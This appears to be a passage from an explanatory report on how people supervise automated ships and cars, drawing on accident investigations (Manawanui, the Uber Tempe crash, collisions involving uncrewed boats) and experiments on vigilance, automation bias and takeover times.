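At least six people were on the bridge in the lead-up to the grounding, but having others there didn't help. One was there to supervise the officer of the watch. The supervisor hadn't finished the training courses on the thrusters, and neither the supervisor nor the captain had the navy's formal endorsement for the ship. The officer of the watch did have it, so the endorsement alone wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before impact. The officer told her that he had full astern on and the ship wasn't stopping, and everything she heard pointed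 to a mechanical failure.

All 75 people aboard HMNZS Manawanui survived its grounding in Samoa, but the ship caught fire and sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, including training, haste, supervision and distraction. The crew had planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning, but the court heard that they skipped them because the ship was too close to the reef.

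### A warning a fraction of a second before impact

The problem in Tempe, Arizona, was different again, because the operator responsible for watching the car was looking elsewhere. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that she was outside a crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting. The operator was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

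The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away at the car's speed of 40 miles per hour. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop in about 50 metres. The software therefore had enough time to stop the car, though the sensor detection doesn't prove that a person could have seen her from that far away at night.

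The software did not use that time because it kept changing how it classified her, with labels including "vehicle" and "other", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Each change reset its record of her movement, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash. The software therefore had no history of her moving sideways and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Any driver would expect this because people do it every day, but it was an unforeseen event for this car because Uber's developers had left it out.

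1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. It then identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path and abandoned the plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had detected the emergency. An ordinary emergency-braking system would have braked hard at this point, even if it was too late to avoid hitting her. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

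Uber relied on the operator to fill this gap, but the car alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, so she had to notice the danger without help. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the car's interior camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB.

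The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but Uber's choices had left her as the only safeguard. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might have watched the road or told the operator to put her phone away. The Uber unit running the tests also had no formal safety plan.

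Uber then made extensive changes and told the NTSB that it estimated its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, for new requirements on companies that test such cars (NHTSA, 2020). Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020. Driverless taxis have since come into use without an operator, so there is nobody in the driver's seat to get distracted or to brake.

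### Collisions without an automation error

Watchkeepers have also failed in collisions where no instrument misled them, so these cases do not show that ships would be safer if people steered them without help.

At about 05:00 on 24 October 2023, the cargo ships Verity and Polesie collided in the North Sea off Germany. The Verity sank in less than five minutes, and five of its seven crew died. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) called the accident "wholly avoidable", according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026).

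The collision regulations required the Verity to keep clear. The MAIB found both watchkeepers were willing to pass much too close to each other, although they had room to manoeuvre. They acted late, and their changes were too small for the other watchkeeper to notice easily. An automatic system with a fixed minimum passing distance might have corrected the choice to pass so close, provided the watchkeepers didn't override it, but better detection equipment would not have.

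This account is incomplete because the Verity carried no voyage data recorder, several of the people who could have explained its movements had died, and restrictions on interviews kept the MAIB from fully exploring the Polesie watchkeeper's reasoning.

Staff ashore were also monitoring the traffic, but they intervened late and did not use the standard phrases that might have shown the crews how serious the situation was. The MAIB considered their second attempt so late that it was counterproductive. As with the fishing boats off Nantucket, people outside the ship could see a problem but didn't get the message across in time. A remote operations centre could have the same difficulty if its staff can warn a ship's crew but not take control.

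In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was at anchor off the east coast of England. This is the easiest kind of collision to predict because an anchored ship barely moves, so the closest point of approach depends only on the moving ship's course. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) cites this accident and the loss of the Verity as reasons to rethink the role of human watchkeepers.

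### Why accident files contain so few saves

Investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong, so their reports seldom include errors that somebody corrected in time. These cases are therefore not good evidence that supervisors rarely catch automation errors.

Suppose that automation makes 100 dangerous errors. If supervisors catch 99 of them, there is one accident to investigate. If they catch only 50, there may be 50 accidents. In both cases, every accident file describes a supervisor who failed. The number that matters is:

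Catch rate = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

Accident reports include almost none of the errors that human supervisors catch, and only some of the errors they miss, since some missed errors do no damage. The reports can show how supervision fails, but not how often.

The Royal Majesty report describes an exception, a fault that the ship's officers had learned to handle by trial and error before the grounding. Sometimes the satellite positions became unreliable and the map jumped around on the radar display, which the officers called "chopping". This usually set off the autopilot's position alarm. The officers switched the autopilot to holding a set course before they acknowledged the alarm, because acknowledging it first made the autopilot accept the false position. The episodes generally lasted a few minutes, and the officers then went back to normal navigation.

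In these cases, people did notice an automation error and work around it. The errors were easy to notice because the map jumped and an alarm sounded. The public record includes these cases only because the same ship later ran aground.

The officers may also have learned the wrong lesson from the saves. They had learned to expect an alarm and a jumping map when the satellite system failed, but on the last voyage there was neither. The NTSB thought they had probably come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver's display. A few months earlier, the shipowner had moved the antenna to stop the chopping. Its cable then ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. The investigators could not determine why the connection failed.

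Near-miss reports are a better source than accident reports for cases where a person prevented an accident. CHIRP Maritime, a confidential reporting programme, lets seafarers describe incidents that did not end in an accident. But reporting is voluntary, and an officer who notices and corrects a wrong position may not think it worth reporting. Officers also cannot report near misses they never noticed. Without knowing how many errors occurred, nobody can use these reports to calculate what share of errors people catch.

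Test drivers' records have a different problem. A company can log every time a driver takes control, including the uneventful times, but it can't observe what the car would have done otherwise. It has to estimate whether the takeover prevented a collision, usually with a simulation. Drivers who take over early out of caution will add many cases in which the car would have avoided a collision anyway.

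Hindsight also makes the warnings in these cases easier to recognize. A reader of the Royal Majesty's timeline knows that every odd light matters, but the second officer saw them one at a time among the ordinary sights of a night watch. The NTSB made this allowance for the radio calls but not for the red lights and the missing buoy, which he could have checked in a minute by changing the radar's range.

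### Having a machine watch the watchkeeper

In its July 2025 annual report, the MAIB said that people are poor monitors and will find other things to do if they are under-stimulated, Marine Link reported. Experiments on supervisors can test that claim more directly than accidents can. The MAIB added that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of problems. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm, left at zero for a whole sea voyage, is at least an example of a useful warning that nobody had switched on.

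One response is to have a person navigate and a machine check for mistakes. The idea predates current AI. In its manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot, STN Atlas warned that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested that, at a later stage of development, the supervision should be "done automatically instead of by the navigator".

Companies now promote versions of this as a "digital watchkeeper". Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops such systems, told Marine Link that an electronic lookout would be most useful when little is changing, such as on the open sea in good weather. People get bored and tired in these conditions. Tervo suggests that the bridge could sometimes be left unattended, which goes further than using a machine to monitor the watchkeeper.

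Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who worked with ABB on the same research project, pointed out that a human lookout does more than report objects and may step in unasked to keep the ship safe if a new problem takes up the officer's attention. Owen thought a digital crew member would have to be "very sophisticated indeed" to do the same.

The accidents suggest that a simpler machine needs its own sources of information, which the Royal Majesty's position alarm lacked. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. It also recommended alarms that continue until somebody turns them off.

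The crew of the Manawanui already knew that they were in trouble, but they needed to know why the controls weren't working. The software could have compared the officer's commands with the autopilot's mode and displayed a message such as "autopilot engaged, manual steering has no effect." A louder alarm might not have saved the ship, since the chart alarm sounded and nobody mentioned it.

In Tempe, a camera inside the car was already filming the operator. Software analysing the video live could have detected that she was looking away and sounded a warning. If she still didn't look up, the car could have slowed down and pulled over. A ship near a reef might instead have to keep steering until someone else reached the bridge or took control from ashore.

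## Accident reports from uncrewed boats

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to question a display or keep a lookout, so it depends on its own sensors, on people watching from elsewhere, and on other mariners seeing it in time to keep clear. Investigators have examined three daylight collisions between uncrewed boats and boats with people aboard, two in August 2024 and one in September 2025.

### Collision avoidance switched off in Baltimore

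In August 2024, an uncrewed boat called the VICAR 602 cut a rowing scull in half in Baltimore. It had a collision-avoidance system, but its operators had switched it off because their safety boat was inside the system's detection area, so people had to keep the lookout instead. According to the US Coast Guard, which closed its report in March 2026, the plan called for three watchers, but only two were present. Both were distracted between 07:57 and 08:00, and the stop command came only after a scream.

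Even at 5 knots, a boat covers about 460 metres in three minutes. A scull that seemed a safe distance away at 07:57 could have been in front of the bow by 08:00. The sculler may not notice the danger either, because scullers face backwards and have to look over one shoulder to see ahead.

Having several watchers helps most when their lapses are unrelated. Suppose each person is distracted 10% of the time. Three people would all be distracted at once 0.1% of the time, and two people 1% of the time, so going from three watchers to two would make an unwatched moment ten times as likely. The real risk could be much higher, because a conversation or an equipment problem can distract everyone at once.

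Switching off the whole system was also a drastic way to deal with one boat whose position everyone knew. Uber made a similar choice when it disabled emergency braking before the Tempe crash. Software could instead ignore the safety boat's track and still react to other traffic, or it could stop steering around obstacles but keep sounding an alarm. Either approach would need testing. For example, a filter that ignores the safety boat might also ignore a scull right beside it.

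### A research boat holding position on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran over a research boat about 5 nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research boat, a SeaTrac SP-48 uncrewed surface vessel (USV), belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which used it to collect water samples. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes it as shaped like a surfboard. It was 15.7 feet long, with only about a foot of its hull above the water.

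Researchers had planned to guide the SP-48 towards shore the next morning to take samples and monitor harmful algal blooms, according to WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*. Meanwhile, it was in "adapted hold" mode, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted beyond a 150-foot radius. Its pilot was monitoring it from home, and its navigation cameras were off. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the software could not assess nearby traffic or take avoiding action.

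At about 19:12, the motorboat collided with the SP-48 at roughly 20 knots. The motorboat's operator, who had six decades of boating experience, never saw the SP-48. The impact tipped the motorboat sharply to one side and threw him to the deck. He got up, stopped the engines and called a towing service. The SP-48 was caught in one of the propeller pods, so the two boats went to harbour stuck together. The operator had minor injuries. The SP-48, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the motorboat needed about $100,000 of repairs.

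The NTSB concluded that the motorboat's operator had only a limited chance of spotting the SP-48. Waves about three feet high could hide its hull, which rose only one foot above the water. At 20 knots, the motorboat covered about 10 metres a second. If the hull became visible at 100 metres, the operator had less than ten seconds to notice it, recognise it as an obstacle and turn.

Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that the motorboat had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and its operator wasn't monitoring the radio or a chart plotter. The Maritime Executive notes that the regulations allowed a boat of that size to operate this way. An AIS receiver would have shown the SP-48, but radar might not have detected its fibreglass hull. The SP-48 also had no way to sound a warning.

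The NTSB found the pilot's monitoring inadequate, but closer attention might not have prevented the collision. The motorboat was not transmitting AIS and the SP-48's cameras were off, so it isn't clear what on the pilot's screen would have shown the motorboat coming.

Working cameras could have given the pilot time to move the SP-48 out of the way. A boat approaching at 20 knots takes three minutes to cover a nautical mile, so the pilot would have had enough time if they had seen it at that distance. Even at 2 knots, the SP-48 would have travelled about 60 metres in one minute, enough to clear a motorboat a few metres wide that was holding its course. The pilot would still have had to judge that course correctly from a camera close to the water and among waves.

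Holding position had probably made the job look easier than it was. An account of SP-48 operations in Marine Technology News praised the boat's "minimal need for remote pilot monitoring" and described three 24-hour periods of station-keeping. This is evidence that the boat could stay in one place without much help, but not that it could do so safely when other boats were passing through.

The same problem affects any fallback in which a ship holds position. The SP-48 was holding position as its normal task, with no reported fault, when a motorboat ran over it. An uncrewed ship that stops after a failure would also need to remain visible, keep a lookout and, if possible, be able to move again.

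Authorities ashore did not immediately know what had happened. WTOL reported that the SP-48 was still unidentified when people found it under the motorboat in a harbour on Monday morning, two days after the collision. NOAA then claimed it. According to a NOAA incident entry (2024), the Coast Guard asked that day for details of the SP-48's operation, lighting and collision-avoidance system.

The NTSB published its findings and six recommendations on 27 October 2026. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) uses the NTSB's term "perceptibility" for how easily others can see, hear or electronically detect a boat.

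| Addressee | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | 1. Develop national standards for the perceptibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety of uncrewed boats. 2. Put those standards into federal regulations. |
| NOAA | 3. Require its uncrewed boats to be perceptible to others. 4. Test whether operators of the vessels usually found in an area can detect them. 5. Match remote monitoring to each boat's actual autonomy, location and mode of operation. |
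| SeaTrac Systems | 6. Modify the SP-48 to make it easier to perceive, as far as practicable. |

The fourth recommendation would require NOAA to consider the equipment that people on other boats use. A test with a commercial ship's radar and AIS would provide little evidence of whether a motorboat with neither could avoid the SP-48.

National rules may take time. According to the NTSB passage that Swanson reproduces, the Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices for uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and began drafting a separate internal instruction in July 2021, but had published neither by the time the NTSB issued its report.

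### The wind-farm collision

The third collision happened at 12:13 on 19 September 2025, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. The Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre vessel with six people aboard, was taking workers to a wind turbine when it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed boat conducting an underwater survey. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Nobody was hurt, and the Iceni Legend returned to port without assistance, although its port bow was damaged and it took on water.

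According to the MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the crew transfer* (2026), the sky was clear and the sun low, with a half-metre swell and a 10-knot wind. The MAIB has completed its investigation, which considered these conditions, the vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other, and the regulations. It is preparing a draft report for a 30-day consultation.

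The interim report gives no causes. It does not state what X18's sensors detected, whether the boat was running collision-avoidance software, what its remote operators were doing, or whether anyone on the Iceni Legend saw X18 before the impact.

CHIRP's confidential report *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a very similar accident. A vessel carrying wind-farm workers reportedly headed into the sun's reflection and hit a low uncrewed boat, which sank immediately. CHIRP thought glare and other environmental factors probably contributed most, but it also questioned whether the crew were using radar and AIS effectively. It advised crews to slow down when glare makes small boats hard to see.

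CHIRP does not name either vessel. The accident may be the one in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, whose causes the MAIB has yet to publish, but the resemblance isn't enough to infer those causes from CHIRP's account.

### Sensing, monitoring and being visible

Sensing and monitoring failed in both the Baltimore and Lake Erie collisions, though for different reasons. The boat being hard for others to see was a central finding only in the Lake Erie case.

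| Boat | Sensing | Monitoring | Visibility to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICAR 602 | Collision avoidance switched off | One of three planned watchers absent, the other two distracted | Not an established cause |
| SP-48 | Cameras off, no ability to assess traffic | Passive, from the pilot's home | About a foot of hull visible, probably a weak radar echo, no sound signal |
| X18 | No finding yet | No finding yet | Under investigation, no finding yet |

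In Baltimore, one person watching closely, with time to send the stop command, might have prevented the collision even with the software off. On Lake Erie, the pilot first needed a way to see the motorboat. A taller or brighter SP-48 could have helped the motorboat's operator see it, but would not have improved the pilot's view.

Small boats with people aboard can be hard to detect too. After the Winslow Griesser hit the fishing boat Desakata, the NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* announced a safety alert encouraging small vessels to fit radar reflectors or AIS transponders. These would also help uncrewed boats if someone on the other vessel is using radar or AIS. A tall, brightly coloured mast could help even when a motorboat's electronics are off.

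An uncrewed boat needs its own lookout even if it is easy to see. A bright mast will not make a swimmer move out of the way, a drifting log cannot avoid the boat, and other boats may be unable to turn in time.

The damage to the Iceni Legend shows that an uncrewed boat weighing only 840 kilograms can endanger people. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* on a capsized uncrewed survey boat asks whether the boat's owners accepted a higher risk because nobody was aboard. It also warns that a damaged boat may have moving parts or live electrical systems that could injure anyone who approaches without knowing its design.

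### Can a remote person be the lookout?

Rule 5 of the collision regulations doesn't explicitly require the lookout to be aboard, but lawyers and regulators could interpret it that way. Swanson describes a study in which a Coast Guard officer argues that uncrewed vessels don't comply with the rules on keeping a proper watch. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that US law generally requires or presumes a crew. An operator therefore can't assume that a person watching a screen satisfies the law.

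The NTSB concluded more narrowly that the SP-48 had no proper lookout because of how NOAA was operating and monitoring it. It recommended matching monitoring to each boat's autonomy, which suggests that remote monitoring can be adequate in some conditions. If no remote person could ever keep a proper lookout, better remote monitoring wouldn't solve the problem.

A remote lookout must see the surroundings clearly enough, pay attention, and be able to act in time. The lookout also needs to hear, since a horn or a shout may be the first sign of a boat outside the camera's view. The SP-48's pilot could not see the surroundings because the cameras were off. In Baltimore, the watchers were not paying attention. People aboard can also fail to pay attention, as happened on the Winslow Griesser with five people on its bridge.

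By this test, a remote pilot plausibly counts as a lookout if the boat sends adequate pictures and sound, the pilot has few other duties, and the controls respond quickly. Someone who only checks a map from time to time to make sure the boat is where it should be is not a lookout, even if called a remote pilot.

The amount of attention a boat needs also depends on what its software can do. A boat that only holds position needs someone to watch the traffic constantly, because it will not move out of another vessel's way. The supervisor could relax because the boat is barely moving, even though other vessels may approach at 20 knots. A boat that can detect and avoid other vessels may need less attention, but only once tests have shown that it does this reliably in similar waters.

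The Coast Guard's own trials on the Great Lakes used a more demanding arrangement. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers, each with radar, AIS and a camera. Human operators piloted them remotely around the clock from control centres in three time zones. Each boat also had collision-avoidance AI and a bright orange sail, according to BTPM's *Coast Guard sail drones coming to Lake Erie this summer* (2026).

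These features address several of the weaknesses the NTSB found in the SP-48's operation. But to determine how well the operators kept a lookout, the Coast Guard would need to record how often vessels came close, how soon the operators or software detected them, and how often both missed one.

### Collisions with avoidance software running

None of the three reports describes an active avoidance system meeting an unforeseen event. The VICAR 602's system was off, and the SP-48 had no means of avoiding traffic. The MAIB has not said whether X18 had an active system. A scull in a harbour and a motorboat on a busy lake are also ordinary traffic that designers should expect. The Baltimore and Lake Erie collisions are therefore evidence of weak oversight, and they reveal little about what working avoidance software can handle.

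One possible exception is a collision between two uncrewed boats in a US Navy programme, which The Maritime Executive covered in *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*. Although the boats were uncrewed, their avoidance software may not have been running. An operator may have been steering one of them, or a crew may have disabled the software for a test. Even if the software was running, another boat nearby would hardly be an unforeseen problem in a programme that operates several together.

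To find out whether software failed to cope with an unforeseen event, investigators would need its logs from before the accident. The logs would have to record whether collision avoidance was on, what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and which manoeuvre it chose. They would also need to know when any human commands were given, because an operator can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. Design records would then show whether the designers had written a rule or supplied training examples for the situation.

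## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In an experiment, researchers can measure what share of the automation's errors people catch, because they plant the errors themselves. Accident reports don't provide this figure, since hardly anyone records the errors that people catch before an accident. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as the number of ships a person has to watch.

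### Why people miss things when a machine does the work

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied long watches in the 1940s because radar operators on British patrol aircraft were missing submarines. He built a clock with a single hand that jumped forward once a second. At irregular intervals, the hand jumped twice as far, and the observer had to press a key. The hand made 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Observers missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The jumps were no harder to see at the end than at the beginning, so the decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, came from watching for so long.

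A person who watches a machine may also rely on it too much. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this with a simplified cockpit simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation dealt with engine faults, and they were supposed to catch any fault it missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the engine to monitor had little trouble catching the faults, so the over-reliance seems to depend on having other work to do. An officer on a bridge nearly always has other work, and so does someone ashore with several ships to watch.

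The Royal Majesty's officers may have changed in a similar way once the map on their display stopped jumping and they no longer had a regular reason to doubt it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an advisory program, which then failed. People who had let the program make the decisions took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked without it. They had noticed the facts about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant. The loss was smaller when the program had only made suggestions and the person still had to choose.

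Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. A supervisor who has lost it may see a ship on the screen but not realise that it is a threat.

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better technology doesn't remove the problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest and come up when something is already wrong. More reliable automation also gives its supervisor less practice. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe summarizes Bainbridge's argument that a person who takes over needs more skill than usual, but skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced.

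Porathe's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked all three tubes that measured its airspeed. The automation had been flying the aircraft and then handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew couldn't make sense of the displays.

An unforeseen event is an extreme case of Bainbridge's argument, because the supervisor has to handle it by default and nobody can have practised for that exact event.

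### Supervising one ship or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the best maritime test of these ideas. The researchers asked 32 people in a simulated onshore control room in Norway to supervise automated vessels and to act if something went wrong. Each person dealt with two events. The first was a handover, in which the automation detected the problem and passed control to the person. The second was a takeover, in which the person had to detect the problem without help.

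The researchers varied five conditions.

| Condition | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Ship navigators, video-game players | Neither group did better |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 minutes, 30 minutes | Changed boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels to supervise | One, three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 60 seconds, 20 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Present, absent | Worse without it |

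Three vessels might be harder to supervise than one because each goes unwatched part of the time. Suppose a supervisor looks at three ships in turn for 20 seconds each. Each ship then goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time, during which it travels about 250 metres at 12 knots. If a problem leaves only 20 seconds to act, that time could run out while the supervisor is looking at the other ships. Decision support helps if it directs the supervisor to the right ship, but it can do that only if the software detects that something is wrong.

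The result for navigators and gamers is harder to interpret. If the groups were equal in size, the study compared 16 navigators with 16 gamers, too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either. The result could mean that a short intervention depends more on reading a screen quickly than on years at sea, but a longer emergency might also call for knowledge that gamers lack, such as how a ship behaves with the wind behind it.

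The order of events also matters, because all the participants had the handover first. When they later had to detect a problem without help, they already knew that things could go wrong and roughly what that looked like. A real supervisor might have gone months without such a reminder. Veitch's open dataset (2023) contains the raw results of the trials, which other researchers can use to measure performance and reaction times.

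A second Norwegian experiment tested judgement more than speed. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters based on real ferry traffic in a fjord. In each encounter, the system alerted the officer and showed its planned route on a chart one or two minutes before it would act. Experts had judged beforehand that half of the plans needed a human to intervene.

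One officer intervened in seven of the eight encounters, so at least three of those interventions were unnecessary. Another intervened only twice and must have left at least two bad plans alone. The officers did well when the traffic was simple. In one of the more complex encounters, five of the seven officers took over from a plan that the experts considered safe. Two of them steered into a close encounter with another vessel without realising it, and in interviews afterwards they still believed they had understood the situation.

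These officers knew exactly when to pay attention, because an alert told them. Their mistakes therefore had little to do with vigilance.

### How long it takes to regain control

Takeover times are longer on ships than in cars. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran early experiments on highly automated inland vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 123 metres in 20 seconds, more than the length of a large Rhine cargo ship. If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by almost 250 metres in that time.

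That figure assumes the supervisor is already at the controls. On a ship with a small crew, the supervisor may be asleep in a cabin. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated how long it would take such a person to take control by treating an ordinary ship as if it were autonomous. From the captain's point of view, the ship runs by itself until an officer calls for help. The captain then has to get to the bridge, work out what is happening and decide what to do.

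In a survey, 47 qualified captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, including the walk to the bridge. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

The captains also recalled that in their most recent emergency call, they took 3.2 minutes on average to take charge, out of about 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful call they could remember, they took 3.1 minutes out of 8.1. They apparently responded at the same speed however urgent the call was, probably because they couldn't judge the urgency until they arrived. These averages leave several minutes to spare, but a captain who needed ten minutes would have run out of time in a typical stressful case.

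These numbers come from memory, and Wróbel and colleagues caution that 47 people can't represent the world's captains. The comparison also favors the automated ship in one respect, because while the captain is on the way, a trained officer is still steering and can explain the problem when the captain arrives. A remote operator wouldn't have to walk to the bridge, but would have only the screens for information.

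Road researchers have far more data. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, the alert used sound or vibration, or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

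| Situation | Takeover time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 110 km/h, mean of the road studies | 2.7 seconds | 83 metres |
| Car at 110 km/h, highly distracted driver | 7–8 seconds | 214–244 metres |
| Ship at 12 knots, operator at the controls | Over 20 seconds | Over 123 metres |
| Ship at 12 knots, captain called in an emergency | 2.9 minutes | 1.1 kilometres |
| Ship at 12 knots, captain called routinely | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 kilometres |

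A simulator test with 60 people measured how quickly distracted drivers took over from automation. After a highly distracting task, 90% had looked back at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. In another simulator study, seven seconds' notice to take over was suitable for two of the three situations tested.

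Part of the difference between cars and ships comes from what researchers measure. Many road studies measure only the time until the driver first steers or brakes. In a test on a closed track, professional lorry drivers reacted in 0.8 seconds on average when the situation was highly critical, but that doesn't mean they had understood it. On the Manawanui, the officer's hands were on the controls throughout, so an experiment that timed only his first movement would have recorded a fast takeover. The crew still took nearly 13 minutes to regain control because they had misunderstood the problem.

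Drivers also have a simpler choice. Braking in lane is often a reasonable first response, though it can cause a rear-end collision. A ship's supervisor may have to check the water depth and several other vessels before turning, and then wait for the ship to respond. A remote takeover is therefore practical only if the ship's system detects the problem minutes ahead, or if its fallback can keep the ship safe in the meantime.

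### Why a second checker helps less than expected

The usual argument for a human supervisor is that a person and a machine are unlikely to miss the same thing. Suppose the machine misses 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000 and an attentive person misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

That would make the pair a hundred times as safe as the machine alone. But the second number has to be the person's miss rate *in the encounters that the machine misses*:

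P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

If the person misses half of those, the probability that both miss an encounter is 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000. The supervisor has only halved the risk, which is fifty times the probability from the first calculation.

| In a million dangerous encounters | Independent failures | Person misses half of the machine's misses |
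|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Person catches | 990 | 500 |
| Both miss | 10 | 500 |

The person's overall record may look equally good in both cases. Someone who misses 500 of the machine's 1,000 failures and 9,500 of the other 999,000 encounters still misses 1 in 100 overall. An examiner who tested that person on ordinary traffic would never discover that they miss half of the machine's failures.

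There are two main reasons to expect the software and the person to fail at the same time. First, fog, glare or a low fibreglass hull can hide a boat from both, especially if the person is ashore and sees only what the ship's cameras send. Second, the person relies on the machine. In Parasuraman's experiment, people missed about two-thirds of the faults that a consistently reliable machine had missed, so it is not pessimistic to assume that someone with other tasks would miss half. Adding another person may not help much either, since the VICAR 602 had two watchers and both were distracted.

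A supervisor can also make a safe encounter dangerous, as two of the officers in the fjord experiment did. In the example above, the machine handles 999,000 encounters correctly. If the person makes 1 in 2,000 of those dangerous by intervening, that adds about 500 dangerous situations, as many as the person prevented. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones on working ships. Before claiming that supervision makes automated ships safer, an operator would need to know how often supervisors prevent dangerous situations and how often they cause them.

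Designers can make a supervisor's judgment partly independent of the software. A direct view of the water, or a camera that feeds only the human's screen, gives the person evidence that the software hasn't filtered. So does an instruction to check the surroundings before looking at the software's plan. The person may still be inattentive, but the same sensor fault can't mislead both the person and the software.

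### What designers have tried

Designers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have built a remote workstation called Prometheus, with a panoramic view and sound that seems to come from the right direction. According to *Situation awareness by design*, a page from the Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the panoramic displays, sound and intuitive controls substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. Christensen and colleagues adapted the same workstation for the handover display in Semantic Lookout, their automatic fallback system. A wide camera view can show the supervisor things the software has no category for, such as smoke from a burning boat. To find out whether supervisors then catch more of the software's misses, a test would have to count the misses they catch.

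Many researchers want the software to show what it has detected, what it plans to do and why, which is usually called *automation transparency*. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* tested such displays with 34 navigators who supervised automatic collision avoidance, and found that the displays affected their situation awareness.

In the fjord experiment, however, officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. They had seen only a proposed route, so a fuller explanation might have helped. Marking every vessel that the software has taken into account would also be useful. If the camera showed an unmarked boat, the supervisor would know that the software had missed it, which even a clear explanation of the chosen route wouldn't reveal.

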